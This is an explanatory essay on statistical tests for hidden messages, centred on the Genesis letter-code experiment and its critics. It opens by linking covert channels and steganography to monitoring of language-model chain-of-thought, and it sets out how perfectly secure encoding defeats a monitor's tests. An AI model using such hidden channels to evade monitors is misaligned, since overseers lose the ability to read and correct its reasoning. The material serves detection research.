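# Testing Text for Hidden Messages: What the Bible Code, Cipher Claims and Authorship Disputes Teach About AI Outputs

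## Covert channels, hidden messages and the logic of a statistical test

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that only the intended receiver knows it exists. Encryption scrambles what a message says but doesn't hide the fact that someone sent it. Besides the real cases in history, people have long alleged hidden messages in scripture, plays and undeciphered manuscripts. McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, observe that serious attempts to prove such claims scientifically began only in the twentieth century, and that a modest effort exposed the bad statistics behind several of them. People now ask whether text written by language models contains hidden messages, and answering that requires vocabulary from both computer security and statistics.

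### Prisoners, wardens and language models

The term "covert channel" goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, in which Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Blocking obvious routes, such as shared files, is not enough. For instance, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that even a tightly restricted bill could leak a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program could read the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels like the machine's load, which were not meant for communication at all, and classed the bill as a legitimate channel that could be misused.

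NIST's definition of a *covert channel*, which the US government currently uses, covers any unintended or unauthorised channel that lets two cooperating parties break a system's security policy while doing only what they have permission to do. For text, this means passing information through a medium not meant to carry it, so that an observer does not notice. Steganography is one way to build such a channel.

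The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the prisoners' problem, the standard story for this subject, in the early 1980s. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) describes a version in which Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden, Eve, reads every letter and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Encryption alone would not help, because a page of gibberish would give them away. Alice needs a letter that looks ordinary but tells Bob the plan. The innocent letter is called the *covertext*, and the letter containing the plan is called the *stegotext*.

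Developers of language models can read more than their models' answers. A reasoning model first writes a *chain of thought*, a set of working notes in ordinary language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that any long enough series of reasoning steps in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, has to pass through these notes because they serve as the model's working memory. A developer who reads them can therefore catch some misbehaviour while the model is planning it. But Korbak and colleagues also point out that a model could in principle use words with meanings that no human reader can recover.

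Other models now do much of the reading. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. According to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI has so far relied on such reading, and its researchers expect it to get harder as models become more intelligent. The monitor has Eve's role, and Alice and Bob may be two models or one model writing notes to itself. However, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) write in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that nobody has yet observed a production model reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else.

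### Three questions that look like one

Suppose prisoners open their letters with "Dear" or "Hello", each about half the time, and Eve finds that 59 of Alice's last hundred letters open with "Dear". Eve might ask whether this differs from what she should expect, whether the difference encodes a message, and whether Bob or anyone else uses it.

People who claim to have found a code tend to show only that a text departs from what was expected, then announce that it contains a message. But Alice's greetings may have changed because she has grown more formal. To show that they carry a message, Eve needs a rule that turns greetings into content, and a reason to think the same rule would not produce equally good content from letters with no hidden message. A decoder's output is not enough, because a decoder can return bits that carry no useful information. For this reason, Dimgba and Williams (2026),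 in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, a study of defences against hidden messages in model output, score the number of bits a decoder returns separately from the number it gets right.

A text may contain a hidden message that its receiver can't use, for example because Bob has lost the key to Alice's code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of steganography on whether the receiver can use the message. It compares how much a text helps a suspected receiver with how much it helps a trusted reader of similar ability who lacks the code. If a model's notes contained coded hints for passing some difficult software tests, they would raise the pass rate of a model that could decode them, but not that of the trusted reader.

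If a text gives only the receiver an advantage, that is good evidence that it holds something the other reader cannot extract. An oddity in the text is much weaker evidence, and the absence of any oddity proves little. Anwar and colleagues point out that hidden content can look entirely normal and that strange text can come from harmless quirks of training.

### What a test measures

Eve's *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no hidden message, under which she expects each greeting to be like the toss of a fair coin. Her *test statistic*, the single number she compares with chance, is the count of "Dear", which is 59. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one she got. For 59 or more heads in a hundred tosses it is about 0.044, which counts as significant under the common convention of treating anything below 0.05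 that way.

The p-value is not the probability that Alice is innocent. To calculate that probability, Eve would also need to know how common hidden messages are. If they are very rare, most of the prisoners whose letters have p-values below 0.05 will be innocent.

A *false positive* occurs when a test flags a text that has no hidden message. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a hidden message when there is one, and it depends heavily on the amount of text. Suppose Alice's code raises the rate of "Dear" to 60 per cent. With ten letters, Eve would have to see "Dear" in at least nine to reject the null hypothesis at 0.05, and the code would produce that only about 5 per cent of the time. A negative result from ten letters is therefore very weak evidence that there is no code. Her power rises to about 62 per cent with a hundred letters and about 97 per cent with three hundred.

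For a given amount of text, Eve can miss fewer hidden messages only by accepting more false alarms. Dimgba and Williams found that a more sensitive detector gave better protection but also led their system to rewrite many replies that had nothing hidden in them.

Testing many features at once makes false positives more likely. If Eve checks twenty unrelated features of the letters, each at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one looks significant in innocent letters is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The *Bonferroni correction* adjusts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests. McKay and colleagues explain that the Genesis letter-code experiment, which claimed that the Hebrew text encodes facts about rabbis who lived long afterwards, used four statistics, so the experimenters multiplied their smallest p-value by four. The correction leaves out any features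 that Eve glanced at and dropped without counting them, although these could also have produced false positives.

When a null hypothesis is slightly wrong, collecting more data makes a false positive more likely. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives an example from watermarks, which are statistical marks that a developer plants in a model's choice of words. A detector uses a secret key to label some words "green" and counts them. Half the words in unmarked text should be green, but a particular key may favour common phrases and shift the share to, say, 0.505. If the words behave independently, the standard deviation of the share in a text of n words is 0.5/√n. At 10,000 words that is 0.005, the same size as the error, so the error is hard to notice. At 90,000 words the same error is three standard deviations, which gives an unmarked text a p-value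 near 0.001. The paper's remedy was to try 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts and keep the key whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when a test is valid and the texts have no watermark.

### When no test can succeed

Cachin turned Eve's predicament into a definition. Eve has a *reference distribution*, the range of texts she expects when nothing is hidden, and she must decide whether a letter came from that distribution or from the distribution of letters with messages in them. Cachin measures the gap between the two by their relative entropy:

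D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

Here P_C(x) is the probability that an innocent letter reads x, P_S(x) is the probability that a letter with a message reads x, and the sum runs over all possible letters. D is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A system is *ε-secure* if D is at most ε, and *perfectly secure* if D is zero, in which case Eve can do no better than guess.

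Under this definition, an Eve who never raises a false alarm will miss a message in an ε-secure system with probability at least 2^(−ε). The definition also shows why Alice should not write too often. If we look only at greetings, the shift from 50 to 60 per cent amounts to only about 0.03 bits per letter. But the evidence accumulates, and for a fixed rate of false alarms, Eve's lowest achievable chance of missing the code shrinks exponentially with the number of independent letters.

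Alice can hide her plan from Eve's tests if she and Bob share a list of random bits, which cryptographers call a one-time pad. She writes the plan in zeros and ones and flips each bit where the pad has a one. She then opens each letter with "Dear" for a zero and "Hello" for a one. The resulting bits are perfectly random, so her greetings are too. Over a hundred letters, Eve counts about fifty of each greeting, as she would expect without a message, and no other test on the greetings will help her. Bob uses the pad to undo the flips and reads a hundred bits of the plan.

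Cachin cautioned that a stream of random bits is perfectly secure only where the warden expects random bits, and no real warden would let prisoners exchange them. The result therefore depends on how accurately the reference distribution describes real innocent text. Nobody has such a distribution for model reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues argue that the obvious way of getting one is circular, because a researcher would need to know which reasoning hides something before collecting a sample of harmless reasoning. Normal reasoning also varies a good deal between models, so a sample from one may be a poor guide to another.

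### Shuffling the data

A *permutation test* avoids part of this difficulty by building its comparison from the data. For example, someone might claim that a book places four people's names mysteriously close to their dates of birth. The table gives invented distances, in letters, from each name to each date.

| | Ann's date | Ben's date | Cleo's date | Dan's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
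| Ben | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Cleo | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Dan | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

With everyone matched to the right date, the distances add up to 2 + 3 + 7 + 3 = 15. The tester can't interpret that total by itself, because nobody knows what total to expect from this book. But there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair four names with four dates, and the tester can work out the total for each. The true pairing has the lowest total, and the next lowest is 18, which comes from swapping Ann's date with Cleo's. If the book has no tendency to put names near their own dates, the true pairing had one chance in 24 of coming first, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04.

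The *permutation rank* is the share of pairings, including the real one, that score at least as well as the real one. If the real pairing had come second, the rank would have been 2/24, about 0.08. Three names allow only six pairings, so even if the real pairing scores best, p = 0.17 and the test has no power at the 0.05 level. With four names, a tester who tried two ways of measuring distance would have to double the 0.04, and the result would no longer be significant. Ten names allow more than 3.6 million pairings, and for longer lists testers score a large random sample of pairings instead of all of them.

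The figure of 1/24 depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that under the null hypothesis every pairing was equally likely to score best. A low rank shows only that the true pairing is special, not why. In a biographical dictionary, for example, names would appear near their own dates because each entry lists them together, not because of a hidden message.

Four precautions guard against such results. *Prespecification* means fixing the data, the method and the criterion for success in writing before seeing any results. Without it, a tester who knows two spellings of Cleo's name can pick the one that lies nearer her date, which biases the test toward the true pairing in a way that shuffling won't reveal.

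A *control text* is a text known to lack the alleged message, and the tester runs the same method on it for comparison. *ByteMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for model output, reports this kind of check on five collections of human writing. In theory, 2.28 per cent of unmarked texts should score above 2 and 0.135 per cent above 3. The actual rates were close to these on most of the collections.

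A *positive control* is a planted message that a working test must find. *STEALTH* (2026), which presents a method for hiding messages in model text, uses positive controls made with a deliberately crude encoder that has known statistical flaws. Tests that used the sender's own model caught the crude encoder, but classifiers that saw only the text had little power, so a negative result from them would have been weak evidence that a text had no hidden message.

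*Adversarial replication* means repeating a study under a protocol that believers and sceptics agree on in advance, so that neither side can dismiss an unwelcome result by blaming the other side's choices.

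## The Genesis letter-code experiment and its permutation test

The best-known statistical case for a hidden message in scripture rests on a permutation test. In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) reported that evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew text spell the names of famous rabbis, who lived thousands of years after Genesis was written, unusually close to their dates of birth or death. They calculated that chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 60,000 tries. Michael Drosnin reprinted the paper in his 1997 bestseller *The Bible Code*, and McKay and colleagues suggest that this may have made it the most printed scientific paper of all time.

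### Words at equal spacing

An *equidistant letter sequence*, or ELS, is a word whose letters lie a fixed number of positions apart in a text, ignoring spaces and punctuation. An ELS with start n, skip d and length k occupies the positions

n, n + d, n + 2d, …, n + (k − 1)d

The phrase "the cat sat" contains "teas" (n = 1, d = 2, k = 4) and "east" (n = 3, d = 2, k = 4). The skip can be negative, in which case the word runs backwards.

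Short words turn up this way in any long text. Genesis has 78,064 letters, and Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay, in *The Torah Codes*, counted 56,769 ELSs in it for the four-letter Hebrew word "Torah". Decades earlier, a rabbi named Weissmandel had noticed one that starts at the first T in the book and has a skip of 50. But given how common the four letters are, about three ELSs for "Torah" should exist at any given skip.

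Witztum and colleagues therefore asked whether ELSs for *related* words lie closer together than expected by chance. They compared the problem to looking at a text in an unknown language with a dictionary that covers only a few words. If "hammer" keeps appearing near "anvil", and "rain" near "umbrella", someone who can't read the text can still infer that it probably means something. A positive result would show that related words tend to cluster, but it wouldn't reveal a readable message.

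### Measuring the closeness of two words

To look for clusters, the experimenters imagined the text wound in a spiral around a cylinder. If each turn holds h letters, letters h positions apart sit directly above one another, and a word with a skip of h forms a vertical column. Two words that are far apart in the ordinary text can be side by side on the cylinder.

Individual finds of this kind are very weak evidence. McKay and colleagues wrapped the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" who mailed bombs, around a cylinder with 158 letters per turn and found "mail" close to "bombs". Witztum and colleagues accepted that any sufficiently long text contains such arrays, and claimed only that Genesis has more compact ones than chance would produce.

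The experiment's closeness measure, c(w, w′), assigns a number to a pair of words, such as a rabbi's name and a date. A program computes it in five steps.

1. It collects ELSs of each word, starting from the smallest skips and stopping at the skip by which a random text with the same letter frequencies would be expected to contain ten.
2. It takes one ELS of each word and chooses up to twenty cylinders on which to look at them. The circumferences are the two skips divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and rounded. On these cylinders the letters of at least one of the words fall close together.
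3. On each cylinder it calculates δ = f² + f′² + l², where f is the distance between neighbouring letters of the name, f′ is the same for the date, and l is the shortest distance from a letter of the name to a letter of the date. The compactness score is 1/δ, and the program adds up the scores from all the cylinders.
4. It gives more weight to ELSs with unusually small skips. For each ELS it finds the longest stretch of text in which no other ELS of that word has a smaller skip. The weight of a pair is the share of the book that both stretches cover. The weighted scores of all the pairs add up to a total, Ω.
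5. It repeats the whole calculation for misspaced versions of the words, in which each of the last three gaps between letters may be up to two positions too long or too short. Five options for each of three gaps make 125 versions, including the evenly spaced one.

The closeness measure is then

c(w, w′) = (number of versions with Ω at least as high as the evenly spaced version) / (number of versions that occur in the text)

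The best possible value of c is 1/125 and the worst is 1. If the evenly spaced version of either word doesn't occur, or fewer than ten versions produce a score, c is undefined. The comparison with misspaced versions corrects for a word's length and letters, since a short word with common letters will have many ELSs, but its misspaced versions will also appear often.

*On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations* (Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg, 1998) gives the example of one of Rabbi Shlomo Luria's names paired with the date of his death, the 12th of Kislev. For this pair, c is 4/125 because only three of the misspaced versions scored as well as the real spelling.

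Plainly there were many other ways to build such a measure. Witztum and colleagues agreed that their definition was not unique, but said that they had fixed it before choosing any sample, and they doubted that changing the details would matter much. The published description was not quite complete, either. McKay and colleagues had to consult the experimenters' programs to learn, for example, whether the distances for misspaced words used the real positions of the letters or the positions they would have had with even spacing. (It was the latter.)

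### From 163 distances to four statistics

Each rabbi had between one and eleven names, nicknames and acronyms, and most of the dates appeared in several forms, roughly like "May 1st" and "1st of May" in English. The 32 rabbis in the published experiment produced about 300 name-date pairs, and c was defined for 163 of them.

The experimenters had two ways of boiling these down to a single number. Let N be the number of defined distances, m the number that are 0.2 or less, and X the product of all of them. Then

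P1 = Σ C(N, i) · (1/5)^i · (4/5)^(N−i), summed from i = m to N

P2 = X · Σ (−ln X)^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to N − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from N. If the distances were independent, and every value from 0 to 1 were equally likely, P1 would be the probability of getting at least m distances of 0.2 or less, and P2 the probability of getting a product as small as X. With just two distances, 0.1 and 0.2, P1 would be 0.04 and P2 would be 0.02 × (1 + 3.91), or about 0.10.

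P3 and P4 are the same calculations as P1 and P2, but without the names of the form "Rabbi X", such as "Rabbi Avraham", which can refer to more than one man on the list.

For the published list, P2 was 1.15 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion. In early drafts, Witztum and colleagues mistakenly presented figures like this as probabilities. The distances are not independent, because the same name is measured against each form of the date. If a name has many well-placed ELSs, all of its distances may be small, and the formula will count the same chance effect several times. In the 1994 paper, the four statistics were only scores, and the probability came from a permutation test.

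### A million ways to pair rabbis with dates

The rabbis came from the *Encyclopedia of Great Men in Israel*. An early version of the experiment used 34 men with entries at least three columns long. For the published test, the experimenters used 32 others, whose entries ran from one and a half to three columns, so that they would not appear to have fitted the test to the data.

In each re-pairing, a rabbi kept his own names but received all the date forms of a randomly chosen man on the list. There are 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, ways to do this. The experimenters drew 999,999 of them at random, added the true pairing, and ranked all one million pairings by each of the four statistics. They also ran the test on six control texts. The table gives the rank of the true pairing out of a million, where 1 is best.

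| Text | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 453 | 5 | 570 | 4 |
| Genesis, letters shuffled | 619,140 | 681,451 | 364,859 | 573,861 |
| Genesis, words shuffled | 883,770 | 516,098 | 900,642 | 630,269 |
| Genesis, words shuffled within verses | 321,071 | 275,741 | 488,949 | 491,116 |
| Genesis, verses shuffled | 211,777 | 519,115 | 410,746 | 591,503 |
| *War and Peace* in Hebrew | 748,183 | 363,481 | 580,307 | 277,103 |
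| Isaiah | 899,830 | 932,868 | 929,840 | 946,261 |

For Genesis, only three random pairings beat the true one on P4, so it ranked fourth in a million. The Bonferroni correction for four statistics multiplies that by four, giving 16 in a million, or 1 in 62,500, which most accounts round to 1 in 60,000. None of the control texts came close to significance.

A rank of 4 in a million is a rough estimate because it depends on how many of the few better pairings happened to be in the sample. McKay and colleagues repeated the test with 200 million random pairings and got a stronger result for P4, about 0.7 in a million. Multiplying by four gives about 1 in 370,000.

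### What Diaconis asked for

The statistician Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been pressing for a better test since 1986. He first asked the experimenters to compare the true distances with those they got after a "randomly chosen cyclic shift" of the dates. This shift moves every date the same number of places down the list, and dates that pass the end return to the top. He also wanted "a fresh experiment on fresh famous people".

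The experimenters' next draft, in 1987, contained the new list of 32 rabbis. But they gave each rabbi the next man's date instead of shifting the dates at random. They also left out the "Rabbi X" names when they did this, and they did not report the significance test that Diaconis had requested. According to McKay's *Brief notes on Gans' Primer*, the data fail that test when the shift is random.

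Around 1988 they submitted a version to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Diaconis was a referee. In 1990 he described a permutation test to Robert Aumann, the academy member handling the paper. The test would use a 32 × 32 matrix, with a row for each rabbi's names and a column for each rabbi's dates. Each cell would hold one number summarising how close all the names in that row were to all forms of the date in that column. The tester would shuffle the columns and see how the true pairing ranked among the shuffled ones. The table of Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan in the previous section is a small version of this design.

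Goldstein and Rinott (2004), in *A Permutation Test For Matching and its Asymptotic Distribution*, set out the general form of the test. If e(i, j) is the score in row i and column j, and π is a re-pairing that gives person i the date of person π(i), the total is

U(π) = e(1, π(1)) + e(2, π(2)) + … + e(n, π(n))

The null hypothesis is that the paired observations have the same distribution under every re-pairing.

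Diaconis and Aumann seemed to agree on the procedure in September 1990, but Witztum and colleagues carried out a different one, which pooled the distances for all the word pairs without first reducing them to one number per rabbi and date. McKay and colleagues write that Diaconis did not notice. He also did not get the third sample of rabbis he had asked for.

Harold Gans, a former cryptologic mathematician at the US National Security Agency who defends the codes, disputes this history. He argues that Diaconis had approved a draft describing the final test in detail, and that Diaconis and Aumann never mentioned a disagreement in their letters to each other. But McKay quotes a recorded interview in which Aumann, whom the experimenters knew as a supporter, confirmed that the test in Diaconis's letter of 5 September "is not what they did". Aumann added that neither he nor Diaconis had been aware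 of the change. The interview seems to settle what happened, although it doesn't show that anyone made the change on purpose.

The academy's journal rejected the paper, which then went to *Statistical Science*. The editor there, Robert Kass, introduced the paper to readers "as a challenging puzzle". Many people took publication as a sign that statisticians endorsed the codes. Kass later explained that none of the reviewers had believed the authors had found anything amazing. The reviewers suspected a flaw in the procedure but couldn't find it, and nobody the journal asked was willing to take the time to reanalyse the data. Kass had published the paper hoping that someone would. Aumann recalls in *Analyses of the "Gans" Committee Report* (Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues) that for many years he had thought the case ironclad.

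### Did every pairing have the same chance?

The 1994 Genesis test depends on exchangeability, and it illustrates how that assumption can fail even when it seems almost self-evident. Nobody would expect a rabbi's name and his date to be related in a text written long before he lived. But Aickin (2010) warns against the widespread belief that permutation tests are valid by construction.

The rabbis' sets of names and dates differ in size, so the number of word pairs depends on which names are matched with which dates, regardless of the text of Genesis. Suppose one rabbi has ten names and a date with six forms, while another has two names and a date with three forms. The true pairing gives 10 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 66 word pairs, while swapping the dates gives 10 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 42.

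McKay and colleagues found that the true pairing gives more word pairs than about 98 per cent of the re-pairings. The formulas for P1 and P2 adjust for the number of distances, but the adjustment is correct only when the distances are independent. They aren't, so pairings with different numbers of word pairs don't have the same chance of producing the best P2. Pairings also differ in how they combine long words with short ones, and common letters with rare ones.

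McKay and colleagues compare this to a long-jump competition on a windy day. Each athlete has the same chance of a helpful gust, so the competition is fair in one sense, but the wind may decide who wins even though the aim is to find the best jumper. The word list in the Genesis experiment is like the wind. The true pairing may have no advantage when averaged over all the lists that someone might have drawn up. But exchangeability fails once the list is fixed, and a very low rank may then be due to a mundane feature of the list rather than anything extraordinary about Genesis.

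It is hard to say how much this mattered. Gans reported that when he kept only the re-pairings with at least as many word pairs as the true one, the rank for P4 *improved*, from 72 to 28 in 100 million. McKay objected that this throws out the re-pairings with fewer word pairs, the ones over which the true pairing may have had an unfair advantage. Having more word pairs may not consistently improve or worsen a pairing's rank. In an early draft, McKay had instead kept only re-pairings with the same number of word pairs as the true one. That made the P2 rank about 24 times weaker, at 127 in a million, though a later draft dropped the figure and mentioned possible errors in the data. If that figure is roughly right, the difference in the number of word pairs exaggerated the result but doesn't fully explain it, since 127 in a million is still about 1 in 7,900.

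McKay also ran the experiment repeatedly with the letters of the dates scrambled, which should have destroyed any code. The ranks were so unevenly spread that the nominal probability of the pattern was about 3 in a trillion. Gans ran a similar check 30 times on data pairing the rabbis with cities and found no problem. But 30 runs are too few to learn much about how often a faulty test gives a rank of a few in a million, and McKay conceded that nobody had done the experiment needed to find out.

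Witztum and colleagues later ran an experiment on the names of nations in Genesis. Bar-Natan and colleagues ran its permutation test with 136 different sets of words. If the ranks had been independent and evenly spread, the lowest should have been around 7,300 in a million. It was about 500 in Genesis, and about as low in a text that combined part of *War and Peace* with the chapter that lists the nations. They also ran the test on ten scrambled versions of Genesis, some of which gave strongly lopsided ranks. These results show that the closeness measure could produce suspiciously low ranks without a code. They can't be used to estimate how large the error was for the rabbis, because the nations experiment had the additional weakness that many of the words it paired shared letters.

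Gans thought that the control texts ruled out a serious flaw, because a broken method should have found codes in them as well. They are evidence against a large, constant advantage for the true pairing, which would have produced good ranks in every text. They are much weaker evidence against a flaw that only occasionally produces extreme results. Suppose a rank of 1 in 1,000 turned up in one text out of fifty, which is twenty times too often. There would still be about an 89 per cent chance that none of the six control texts showed such a rank.

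### A result that depended on four rabbis

P2 and P4 are based on multiplying distances together, so the smallest distances have a very large effect. Changing one distance from 0.5 to 1/125 divides the product by more than sixty. McKay and colleagues found that removing the four rabbis who contributed most, out of 32, weakened the overall result from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One name out of 102 accounted for a factor of ten, and the five most influential names together accounted for a factor of 860. These rabbis and names were not especially important or common.

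Removing the best-scoring data would weaken even a genuine effect, so this isn't a fair retest. But the figures do show how little someone would have to change to get a much stronger result. Including those five names, for good reasons or bad, made it hundreds of times stronger.

The design that Diaconis proposed is less exposed to the problem of unequal numbers. Each re-pairing uses one cell per rabbi, however many names and date forms went into that cell. McKay and colleagues tried filling the cells with the average distance, and then with the smallest distance, which Diaconis had used informally himself. Both gave results hundreds of times weaker than the published ones. (The smallest distance doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a cell with sixty word pairs has more chances of containing a very small one than a cell with six.)

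Gans objected that an average is a poor way to detect a code. If one distance is one in a million and another is a half, their average is about a quarter, which hides how small the first one is. He added that McKay had tried averaging the logarithms of the distances, which gives small values more weight, and had obtained a rank of 8 in a million. McKay answered that he could invent hundreds of methods that give strong results and hundreds that don't. The two he had reported were the ones Diaconis had specified, the smallest distance (in a letter) and the average (in a telephone conversation). Gans has a point about averages, but a method chosen after seeing which ones work is weaker evidence than one the referee had named.

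Even a result hundreds of times weaker than 4 in a million is no worse than about 4 in 1,000. That would count as significant in many fields, although it might miss the threshold of 1 in 1,000 that Gans says Diaconis had set for publication. So McKay and colleagues did not think the flaws in the test could be shown to explain the result. For the sake of argument, they agreed to reject the null hypothesis and accept that "something interesting is going on". They thought the cause was the way the names and dates had been chosen.

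## How choices in the data produced the Genesis result

Someone had to decide which of the rabbis' names to use and how to write their dates. Statisticians call such decisions *researcher degrees of freedom*, choices a study leaves open that someone can make, knowingly or not, in favour of the result they want. McKay and colleagues asked whether the Genesis experiment left enough freedom to produce its result without a code, and whether there was evidence that someone had used that freedom. They called the suspected process *tuning* and did not speculate about who might have done it or how.

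### Which names, and which way of writing a date

The experimenters had little freedom in choosing the rabbis, because the length of a rabbi's encyclopedia entry determined whether he was included. They made at least seven mistakes in applying this rule, but these hardly affected the result.

The names left far more room for choice. Rabbinical literature refers to the same man by his given name, his family name, an acronym or the title of his best-known book, often in several spellings. Witztum and colleagues used far fewer than half of the names their rabbis were known by. Their 1994 paper credits the list to Shlomo Zalman Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who worked "on the basis of a computer search" of Responsa, a database of rabbinical rulings. Havlin explained in 1996 that he had also relied on his scholarly judgement, although many readers took the paper to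 mean that the search was mechanical. The list omits many names that are in the database and includes some that are not. Havlin also acknowledged several mistakes.

Hebrew dates are written entirely in letters, and a writer can attach "in" or "of" to the day or the month. There are therefore at least eight ways to write a date such as 13 Adar, and the experimenters used three. McKay and colleagues ran the permutation test with each form alone. The table gives the best of the four permutation ranks, as a fraction, for the first list of 34 rabbis and the published list of 32. The last column gives McKay's count of each form in Responsa, from *The Choice of Date Forms*.

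| Date form | Used? | First list | Second list | Uses in Responsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Adar | yes | 0.166 | 0.000017 | 7,765 |
| in-13 Adar | yes | 0.000008 | 0.0088 | 481 |
| 13 in-Adar | yes | 0.0061 | 0.0088 | 2,771 |
| in-13 in-Adar | no | 0.068 | 0.429 | 1,296 |
| 13 of-Adar | no | 0.582 | 0.274 | 308 |
| in-13 of-Adar | no | 0.282 | 0.618 | 71 |
| 13 *of* Adar (separate word) | no | 0.712 | 0.046 | not given |
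| in-13 *of* Adar (separate word) | no | 0.468 | 0.136 | not given |

Each of the three forms the experimenters used does very well on at least one list, and the other five do badly on both. Doron Witztum, the lead experimenter, replied that he and his colleagues had used the most common forms, citing counts from modern authorities that grouped the forms in pairs. When McKay counted the forms separately across the whole database, he found that "in-13 in-Adar", which the experimenters left out, was more than twice as common as "in-13 Adar", which they used.

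The two lists also owe their success to different date forms. The first list's result depends mostly on "In-13 Adar", which is only weakly successful on the second list. The second list's result depends mostly on "13 Adar", which fails on the first. This weakens the claim that the second list confirmed the first.

Gans, who defends the codes, replied that the experimenters can't have tuned the date forms for the published result, because they had already fixed them for the first list. This is a good argument against direct tuning of the dates. But the names for the second list were new, and someone choosing among them could have favoured those that did well with the existing date forms.

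### How few choices it takes

Suppose sixteen names could reasonably go in or stay out. There are then 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible lists. If each list had its own independent chance of producing a result of 1 in 60,000, the probability that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 1/60,000)^65,536 ≈ 0.66

So someone who could try every list would have about a two-in-three chance of matching the Genesis result in a text with no code.

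This calculation is only a rough guide, because the lists would share most of their names and their results would not be independent. However, a tester would not need to try all 65,536 lists. If including or omitting each name changed the result by a factor of two, and the effects multiplied, the tester could try the names one at a time and keep the better option. After sixteen trials, the result would be 65,536 times better than if every choice had been made the wrong way. Some of the names in the real experiment changed the result by much more than a factor of two.

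Gans argued that an honest tester can correct for unreported trials by multiplying the p-value by the number of trials. McKay answered with an example in which ten preliminary trials each settle one choice, and each choice halves the p-value. The official experiment then gives a p-value of 1 in 10,000. Gans's correction multiplies this by eleven, for the ten trials and the official one, and gives about 1 in 900. But the ten choices together reduced the p-value by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the real figure is close to 1 in 10. McKay and others built mock experiments to demonstrate this effect, and reached results near one in a million with fewer than a hundred trials.

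### A "code" in *War and Peace*

Finding striking words in an ordinary book is easy. Drosnin, who wrote *The Bible Code*, said he would believe his critics if they found the assassination of a prime minister encoded in *Moby Dick*. McKay found several assassinations there, including Indira Gandhi's. This met Drosnin's challenge, but the critics still had to reproduce the statistical result.

In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"*, Bar-Natan and McKay (1997) deliberately tuned the published list of names, keeping 83, dropping 20 and adding 29. The new list gave a result of one in a million on the same stretch of a Hebrew *War and Peace* that Witztum and colleagues had used as a control text, but nothing of interest on Genesis.

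Many of the changes replaced one valid spelling with another. For example, the original list spelled Rabbi Haim Benveniste's name "Benbenest", and the new one used "Benbenesti", which is two to three times as common in Responsa. Rabbi Haim Capusi's surname has two spellings, and the experimenters' own rule required both, but they used only one. Bar-Natan and McKay made what they called "the opposite mistake" and used only the other.

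Even a careful scholar has room to choose how to spell the name Krochmal. Bar-Natan and McKay suspected that the published spelling was not the original one, and traced the name through old biographies, a family letter and a tombstone to a different spelling, which is also the Yiddish word for starch. When Witztum objected and cited a source with a third spelling, they switched to that one.

Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Bar-Ilan, compared the two lists and found "no essential difference" between them. In *A Letter by Professor Menachem Cohen* (1997), he wrote that Havlin's list had no scientific basis and resulted from inconsistent and arbitrary choices. In a passage reprinted in *Concerning Witztum's response to our article*, Witztum objected that such a judgement needs an expert in rabbinical bibliography and said Cohen was not one. Another rabbi who looked at both lists called them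 "equally appalling".

Witztum (1998) gave a more substantial reply in *A Refutation Refuted*, arguing that Havlin had followed rules and that the *War and Peace* list succeeded only by breaking them. For instance, Havlin used an acronym shared by several rabbis only for the most famous of them, and he excluded abbreviations that people wrote but never pronounced. Witztum also described eight of the added names as complete fabrications. Gans concluded that if the critics had to break the rules to succeed, the rules must have left too little room for tuning.

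This reply depends on when the rules were written. The experimenters set out some spelling rules in 1986, but McKay and colleagues point out that most of the rules Witztum relied on first appeared in Havlin's 1996 letter, nine or ten years after the lists. Anyone can write rules that fit a finished list, so the fit is little evidence of how the list was made. The critics also found that the published names broke the rules repeatedly. In one case, Witztum defended a signature that appears in a single edition of one book, although he rejected some of the critics' names as too unusual.

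The *War and Peace* list shows that choosing names could produce a result as strong as the one published for Genesis. It can't show that this happened, because an honest compiler would have had the same names to choose from as a dishonest one.

### Changing one choice at a time

To look for signs of tuning, McKay and colleagues changed the experiment's arbitrary choices one at a time, keeping everything else the same, and checked whether each change made the result stronger or weaker.

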